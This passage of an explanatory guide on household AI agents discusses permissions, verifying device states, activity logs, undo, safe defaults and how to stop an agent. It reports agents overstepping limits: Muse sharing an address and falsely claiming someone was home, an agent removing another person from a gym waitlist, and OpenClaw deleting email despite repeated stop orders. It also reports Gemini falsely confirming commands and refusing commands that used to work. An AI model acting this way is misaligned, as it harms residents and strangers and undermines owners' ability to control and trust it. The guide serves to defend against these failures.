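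At first it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions, as Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*. EconoTimes later reported that Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He thought this covered answers to questions about the keyboard, and that Muse would ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. But the permission also covered a reply template that contained the address. A Meta executive said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". According to Robb, Meta plans to make the prompt clearer.

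This is a misconfiguration, like the heating rule that left the teenager's bedroom cold. Meta's finding may be correct, but it is a poor defence of the design, because the permission covered Marketplace messages as a channel, while Robb was thinking about what the messages would say. Answering "Does it have a number pad?" doesn't commit a seller to anything, but accepting an offer may create a contract, and giving out an address affects everyone who lives there. In the example home, a stranger at the door at night would be as much a problem for the lodger and the fifteen-year-old as for the person selling the keyboard.

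A platform could require separate permissions for answering questions, agreeing on a price, sharing an address and arranging a visit. Even with all four permissions, "Yep, I'm here!" would still have been false. An agent shouldn't tell an outsider that someone is at home unless that person has just confirmed it, and it shouldn't reveal that the house is empty either.

### Pressing the user's interest too far

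Some harm falls entirely on people other than the user. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* retells a story from the Australian broadcaster ABC about a man, Andrew, who asked an agent to book him a gym class. The agent booked the class, but also tampered with the waitlist to move him up and removed someone ahead of him.

This story shows a gap in the limits described so far, though one second-hand account can't show how often agents behave like this. The action cost Andrew nothing, so no spending limit would have applied, and the person who lost a place never got an approval prompt. Andrew would presumably have known without being told that he couldn't cross out other people's names, but an agent that treats "book me a class" as a goal to reach by any available means may not respect that limit.

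The gym's booking system should have refused the change, because a customer's login shouldn't allow edits to other customers' bookings. The household's platform can also restrict the agent to its user's own bookings and orders. Negotiation is harder to restrict, because even ordinary messages can be unfair. For example, an agent asked to get a better price from a plumber might invent a cheaper quote. The household can forbid false statements, but software can't check most of them, so the agent should use only facts that the user supplied or that it can trace to a source.

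### Drafts, recipient lists, delays and disclosure

A household can limit messages in four ways. It can have the agent write drafts for a person to send, restrict who receives messages, delay sending so that someone has time to cancel, or tell recipients that an agent is writing. The table shows how each limit applies to three mistakes.

| Control | Gives a buyer the home address | Sends a bill to the wrong Sam | Sends the employer a tactless email |
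|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Stops it if the seller reads the draft | Stops it if someone notices the name | Stops it if the account holder reads the draft |
| Recipient list | Stops it only by blocking all new buyers | Stops it unless both Sams are on the list | Doesn't stop it if the employer is on the list |
| Sending delay | Stops it if the seller looks in time | Stops it if someone looks in time | Stops it if the account holder looks in time |
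| Disclosure | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it, but the employer knows who chose the words |

Drafts give the user the most control, but the user has to approve each one, which causes the same fatigue as other approval prompts. A recipient list needs no attention once someone has set it up, and ordinary software can enforce it. The list works better if it pairs each recipient with a purpose. The agent could send meter readings to the electricity company and report absences to the school, but write a draft for anything else.

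A delay is less useful than it sounds. If someone checks their phone at random moments, once every $m$ minutes on average, the chance that they check it during a delay of $d$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-d/m}.$$

If an agent holds each message for ten minutes before sending it, a user who checks every half hour on average has a 28% chance of seeing it in time. If the user notices the mistake in four out of five bad messages they see, they stop about 23% of all bad messages. A one-hour delay raises this to 69%, but an hour is too long when a buyer is waiting outside for a reply. Delays suit emails that can wait, such as a reply to an insurer.

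Disclosure lets the other person allow for the agent's mistakes. Muse wrote from Robb's account, so "Yep, I'm here!" looked like a message from Robb. A label such as "written by an AI agent, not yet confirmed by the seller" might have led the buyer to ask for confirmation before setting out. Some people will be offended to get a reply labeled as automated from a friend, and a dishonest buyer who knows that an agent is reading may try a prompt injection. But the recipient may make a wasted journey if the agent is wrong, which is a good reason to tell them.

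In the example home, the agent could send routine messages to listed recipients by itself, with a label, and only draft messages to everyone else. Whoever the recipient is, it should ask before it shares the address, agrees to a price or invites anyone to the house. The lodger should also hear about a stranger's visit before it happens.

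## Checking, undoing and stopping what the agent does

An agent can stay within every limit and still give a false report. Muse wrongly told a buyer that the seller was at home, and a household agent could tell someone in bed that the front door is locked when it isn't.

### Sent, accepted and changed

Suppose the lodger tells the hall speaker to lock up at 10 p.m., and the agent replies, "The front door is locked." The agent could base that reply on any of four kinds of evidence.

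| Evidence | What it shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Command sent | The agent called the lock tool | The command may not have reached the lock |
| Command accepted | The platform or the lock returned no error | The bolt may have jammed |
| State reported | The lock reports that its bolt is out | The door may be ajar with the bolt out |
| State confirmed | A separate sensor also shows the door closed | The sensor may be faulty, or its reading old |

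The agent should claim only what the evidence supports. For example, if a door lock accepted the command but sent no reading of its state, the agent should say, "I've told the door to lock, but I can't confirm that it did."

The agent has to wait until the room has had time to warm up before it checks the heating. If the hall is still at 17 degrees an hour after the agent set the thermostat to 20, the boiler may be off, and the agent should tell someone.

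A check can also return a correct reading of the wrong property. *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026) describes a fault that set the alarm volume on some smart-home devices to zero. A check that confirmed only that the alarm existed and had the right time would have missed this fault.

The value of a confirmation depends on how often it appears after a failure. Suppose 2% of lock commands fail, and the agent says "locked" after every success and after nine in ten failures. Once it has said so, the chance that the command failed is

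$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 1} \approx 1.8\%,$$

which is barely lower than before it spoke. If a sensor instead reads "closed and bolted" after 99% of successes and 5% of failures, that reading cuts the chance to about 0.1%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a household gains little from an agent that almost always reports success.

### Two faults in September 2026

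Dozens of smartwatch owners reported that Gemini no longer controlled their smart home devices. McNeal (2026), in *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*, writes that Gemini said it had carried out their commands when nothing had happened. The first person to report the fault found it with lights, air conditioning, a vacuum cleaner and other devices. Commands given through a phone, a smart speaker or the Google Home app on the watch worked, so the devices were probably fine, and checking the state of any of them would have shown that Gemini's confirmation was false.

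Google later said it had fixed the fault, according to *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026). By then, some drivers had a different problem, with Gemini refusing commands that had worked for months. It told one driver that it "cannot control smart home devices through Google Maps while driving". The cause was unclear, and Google had not yet commented. The refusal is annoying but much safer than a false confirmation, because the driver knows the air conditioning is still off.

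The other fault was in Gemini Live, the assistant's free-flowing conversation mode, which picked up its own voice through the microphone and answered itself. One user described it hearing its own spoken confirmation of a timer and setting the same timer again (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?*). Google acknowledged the self-interruptions and said it had begun to roll out improvements, but it didn't name a cause or the devices affected. In its changelog of 16 September, Google said it had "addressed" the interruptions but didn't mention duplicate timers (reproduced in Kellen, 2026, *Google Home Gets 15+ Major Improvements*).

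Checking the device would not have caught the second timer, since the command worked and the timer was real. The mistake was about who had asked. Whether such a repeat does harm depends on the command. Setting a thermostat to 20 twice leaves it at 20, but "two degrees warmer" raises it by four when it runs twice. In mathematical terms, a command $f$ is safe to repeat if

$$f(f(x)) = f(x)$$

for every state $x$ of the home. An agent can therefore turn "two degrees warmer" into "set to 20" before it calls the tool. For timers, orders and payments, which have no such form, the platform can hold back an identical request that arrives within a few seconds, and ignore speech that matches what its own speaker is playing.

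### How owners explain a failure

People often can't tell what has gone wrong even without a language model. *When Smart Devices Are Stupid*, by He, Martinez and colleagues, reports a July 2018 online survey of 72 smart device owners. A network failure or power cut had frustrated 25 of them, and nine said they couldn't work out why their devices had lost their connection.

Some people suspected a break-in when devices went offline. One participant's sister-in-law was out of town when her outdoor cameras shut off. She thought someone had tampered with them and asked the participant to check the house, but the cause was a local power cut. Mistaking a break-in for a power cut may be worse. A participant in Florida lost power in almost daily thunderstorms, and someone used to that could easily dismiss a camera that a burglar had unplugged.

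Many were also wary of changing anything. Fifty-nine of the 72 people had never written a rule or program for their devices, mostly because they had no programming experience and expected learning to be a burden. Some feared they would break the system. The seven who had written rules but no programs reported no difficulty, though people who expected trouble had probably not tried.

One participant had a rule that copied security footage to Dropbox. It failed about half the time, when other people in the house were using the internet heavily. He fixed it by adding a rule that checked whether the file had arrived. An agent that controls a lock likewise needs to check the lock's state after sending a command.

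The survey's respondents were young, and its questions were specifically about outages, learning features and rules, so its results can't show how common these problems are among all owners. It also excluded voice assistants. An agent removes the need to write rules, but when a camera goes dark, a worried owner has to consider the agent as a possible cause, along with a burglar, a power cut or another resident.

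### What an activity record must show

A useful record lets someone rule out those possible causes one at a time. The platform should write the record, because a model that wrongly reports success could also write a wrong log. The entry below, for the example home, shows who should be able to see each part.

| Part of the entry | Example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The lodger, through the hall speaker, 10.04 p.m. | All adult residents |
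| The words, and what the agent understood | "Lock up", understood as "lock the front door" | The lodger |
| What the agent did | Sent the lock command, which the lock accepted | All adult residents |
| What the sensor then read | Bolt out, door ajar, 10.05 p.m. | All adult residents |

The second row, which records the agent's interpretation, lets a reader tell a misunderstanding from a fault. If the lodger had meant the back door too, every other row could be correct and the house would still be open. The platform should store the interpretation before the action runs, so that an explanation written afterwards can't replace it. If the platform doesn't recognise a voice, the first row should show "unknown" rather than the platform's best guess.

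The record also needs entries for things that should have happened but didn't, such as "The 7 a.m. heating routine did not run." *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some routines users had tied to a morning alarm failed to run in September 2026. A log of commands would not show such a failure, because there was no command to record.

The record should also include lost connections and their causes, if known. Makers could compare a lost connection with reports from other homes nearby and tell the residents if the whole area has lost power, as He and colleagues suggest. Old readings can still mislead. Google's September changelog mentions sensors, cameras and smoke detectors that were online but could appear greyed out in its app. Each reading should therefore include the time the device sent it.

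Other residents should see enough to understand what happened to shared devices, but not one another's questions, messages or memories, for the reasons given in the discussion of coercion. Door codes need particular care because, if each resident has their own, a lock's history could show when everyone comes and goes. Google, for example, lets owners view the history of its Nest x Yale lock in the Home app. The ordinary view can show the agent's actions and leave out residents' own movements, which aren't needed to find out why the agent unlocked the door.

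Permission to read a home's event history should be separate from permission to operate its devices, because an agent that only has to turn on lamps doesn't need the history. In September 2026, Google began letting outside agents, including Claude and OpenClaw, use the devices and event history of a Google Home through the Model Context Protocol. Kellen suggests asking such an agent to check the cameras to see what the children did after school.

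### Three kinds of undo

Undo works differently depending on whether the household can restore the earlier state, can only make up for the action by spending money, time or effort, or can do neither.

| Kind of action | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Heating, lights, a new automation, a calendar entry | Restore the earlier setting and remove whatever caused the change |
| Compensable | A returnable purchase, a wrong appointment, a bill paid twice | Cancel, return or ask for a refund, and note any cost that remains |
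| Irreversible | An address sent to a stranger, a private email read aloud, a door opened to an intruder | Stop further harm and tell everyone affected |

Even the reversible kind needs some care. Suppose the agent turns the heating up from 18 to 21 at six o'clock, and the lodger sets it to 19 at seven. If the account holder presses "undo" at eight, restoring 18 would erase the lodger's choice. The platform should store the value before the action, $x_{\text{before}}$, and the value the agent set, $x_{\text{set}}$, and restore the first automatically only if

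$$x_{\text{now}} = x_{\text{set}}.$$

Otherwise it should show both changes and ask. It should also ask before an undo that could cause harm, such as turning a heater back on in an empty room or locking the door again while the cleaner is in the garden.

A change that has been undone will happen again if its cause remains. If an automation turned the heating up, it will do so again tomorrow unless someone pauses it. When a task had several steps, the platform should undo them from last to first, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

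An action can also become harder or impossible to undo as time passes. A deleted email is easy to restore from the bin, but only until the provider erases it. The household can cancel an order for free until the shop sends it, but after that has to return the goods. If the shop refuses the cancellation or return, the matter becomes a payment dispute. Because these options expire, the record should show any deadline for undoing an action, such as "you can cancel this until 6 p.m.".

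The agent shouldn't offer an "undo" button for an irreversible action. If it has given a buyer the home address, a second message can cancel the visit, and the residents can prepare for a stranger at the door, but the buyer still has the address.

### Safe defaults when the service fails

In August 2026, some Google Home devices stopped setting alarms by voice for several days. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google Home made users say the weirdest thing to set an alarm* that the fault affected both Gemini and the older Google Assistant, and displays made by both Google and Lenovo. Some people found that alarms still worked if they asked for an exact hour. Because the fault affected both assistants and both makers' displays, the cause was probably in a shared service, which users could not repair themselves.

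A missed alarm is a modest loss, but heating controls can fail too. In the survey by He and colleagues, one participant's ecobee thermostat "was acting up" after a 45-minute power cut, and its owner had to program it again from scratch. This is one person's recollection, but in January such a failure could leave a house cold until somebody who knows the settings gets home.

Going back to the last setting is not always right either. In the researchers' example, the power is out from 7 p.m. to 1 a.m. Turning a lamp back on because it was on beforehand would light up a bedroom in the middle of the night, but the residents might well want the air conditioning to come back on. The researchers propose that owners choose a recovery state for each device. If a rule turns the lights off at ten, software in the house could also work out that the lamp should now be off.

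**The front door** should stay locked from the outside when the agent, the internet or the power fails, because an intruder can get through an unlocked door within seconds, before anyone has read a warning. People inside must be able to open it by hand, and residents outside need a key or a code that works without the internet.

A failed connection can also make commands arrive late. Suppose the agent sends an unlock command for a courier at 5 p.m., the connection drops, and the command reaches the lock at 11 p.m. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a home system that rejects out-of-date or unauthorised commands before a device acts on them. The system has separate parts for planning, checking, authorisation and device control, and it keeps a history of what ran. Three live demonstrations show that the design can work, but not how often it would fail in an occupied home.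 An expiry time on every unlock command would be enough to solve the courier problem.

**The heating** leaves more time. A simple model of an unheated house, with an indoor temperature $T_0$ at the start and $T_{\text{out}}$ outside, is

$$T(t) = T_{\text{out}} + (T_0 - T_{\text{out}})\,e^{-t/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ describes how well the house holds its heat. With $\tau = 30$ hours, freezing weather outside and 20 degrees inside, the house falls to 16 degrees after about seven hours and to 5 degrees after about 42. A failure at midnight would make for an unpleasant breakfast, while a failure during a week's holiday could freeze the pipes.

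A thermostat that loses contact with the agent in winter should keep the heating on at a moderate fixed temperature, such as 18 degrees, or higher if someone at home is ill. Turning the heating off is dangerous, and keeping the last setting is unreliable because it might be 12 from when everyone was out, or 26 because the agent misheard. Slightly overheating the house costs some money but does much less harm than leaving it too cold. The thermostat has to store this default itself and keep it through a power cut. If the boiler has no power, no setting will help, so someone outside the house should get a warning.

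Residents shouldn't leave the recovery to the agent, because the models that Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested on power cuts and similar faults scored below 50%, as described earlier.

### An agent that kept going

The safety researcher whose agent deleted her email, mentioned in the discussion of approval, was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program shortened the conversation to make room, a step called compaction, and by Yue's account this removed her instruction to wait.

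Willison describes screenshots in which a Meta executive told her OpenClaw agent "Do not do that" at 6.01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03. The agent kept running commands, one with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, as quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and stopped it there, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

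The case rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots and can't show how often agents behave like this, but it shows two weaknesses that a household can avoid. Her restriction existed only as text in the conversation, so it disappeared along with that text. Her order to stop was also only text, so it could work only if the model read and obeyed it. A stop control has to end the program or cut off its access to tools, whatever the model is doing.

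A speed limit also helps. If an agent deletes one message a second and its owner needs four minutes to reach the computer, it will delete 240 messages before the owner can stop it. With a limit of ten deletions a minute, it will delete 40.

### Stopping an agent, in order

The steps below start with the fastest source of new harm. Before taking them, a person should deal by hand with anything that is dangerous right now, such as an open door or a heater beside a curtain.

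1. **Halt the running task.** Use the platform's stop control, or close the program on the computer that runs it. A chat message is not enough.
2. **Revoke the agent's tokens.** Do this with the mail provider, the bank and the home platform, since removing an account in the agent's own settings may leave the token valid.
3. **Cancel schedules.** These include automations the agent wrote, delayed commands, unsent messages, standing purchase instructions and open payment mandates. Keep automations that protect the house, such as closing the water valve after a leak alarm, if they can run without the agent.
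4. **Change shared passwords.** Use a device the agent has never controlled, and sign out all other sessions, because changing a password doesn't end them on every service.
5. **Confirm device states.** Walk round and look at the door, the heating, the oven and the camera. The agent's statement that everything is off is the weakest evidence available.

Each step removes something that the others leave in place.

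| Missed step | What survives | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the task | The running program | It keeps deleting files on the computer, which needs no token |
| Revoke tokens | Access to the accounts | The agent restarts next morning and reads the mail |
| Cancel schedules | Automations that the platform runs by itself | The door unlocks on Tuesday at ten for a visit that nobody expects |
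| Change passwords | Saved logins and open browser sessions | The agent logs in again and obtains a new token |
| Confirm states | Whatever the agent last set | The camera keeps recording and the heating stays off |

Someone who gets each of the five steps right nine times in ten completes them all only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time, if the slips are independent. A platform could reduce this risk by putting the first three steps behind one button that then lists what it stopped and what it couldn't reach. Any resident should be able to halt a task on shared devices, because a mistaken halt does little harm when the lock and the thermostat have safe defaults. The household can test the button once from each adult's phone during a harmless task, such as a long series of lamp changes.

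Giving each agent its own token makes the second step easier, because revoking that token stops one agent without disconnecting everything else in the home. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their Home Assistant agent a token that expired automatically and that an authorised user could revoke earlier in the settings. When they asked for information from off-limits parts of the system, the agent tried to get it with the tools it had and failed.

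Even after all five steps, the company behind the agent still holds copies of the household's data. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) says testers of Instinct, an invitation-only personal assistant, reported that it still brought up a user's inbox hours after the user had revoked its access, and at first refused to delete stored Gmail data. ClawBeat's *Instinct’s powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, describes the same complaints and refers to "indexed" mail. The assistant was most likely reading its own copy. These are second-hand accounts of a few early testers, but the problem follows from how tokens work, because revoking one blocks new reading and deletes nothing. The household has to ask the company separately to erase what it holds, and the terms of service may limit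 what the company will erase.

### When someone moves out

If the lodger leaves, only part of the procedure for shutting down the agent applies. The household removes the lodger's door code, voice profile and sign-in. The lodger disconnects any email or calendar they linked and takes or erases the agent's memories of them. Google's Home app can manage passcodes and schedule guest access for the Nest x Yale lock, so a household with that lock could schedule the lodger's access to end on moving day.

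Less obvious traces of the former lodger remain in the automations. If the home counts as empty only when all four residents' phones are away, and the lodger has left an old phone charging in the back bedroom, the heating will never switch to its "away" setting. In the earlier heating vote with fixed ballots at 20, the result was 20 degrees with the lodger's wish and 21 with only the two adults' wishes, so the house will stay a degree cooler until somebody deletes the lodger's stored wish.

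Removing access is harder when the person moving out is the account holder, because their login controls everything. From another city, they could still watch the living room or turn down the heating, the latter perhaps by accident, because their phone keeps sending commands such as "I'm leaving home". Before moving day, the account holder should transfer the home to a remaining adult, who then revokes the old login, replaces the shared card and checks every device. If the account holder won't cooperate, the others may have to reset each device and set it up again, which usually erases the history and the automations. If the departure follows abuse, the others should get specialist advice before resetting devices or changing access in any other way.
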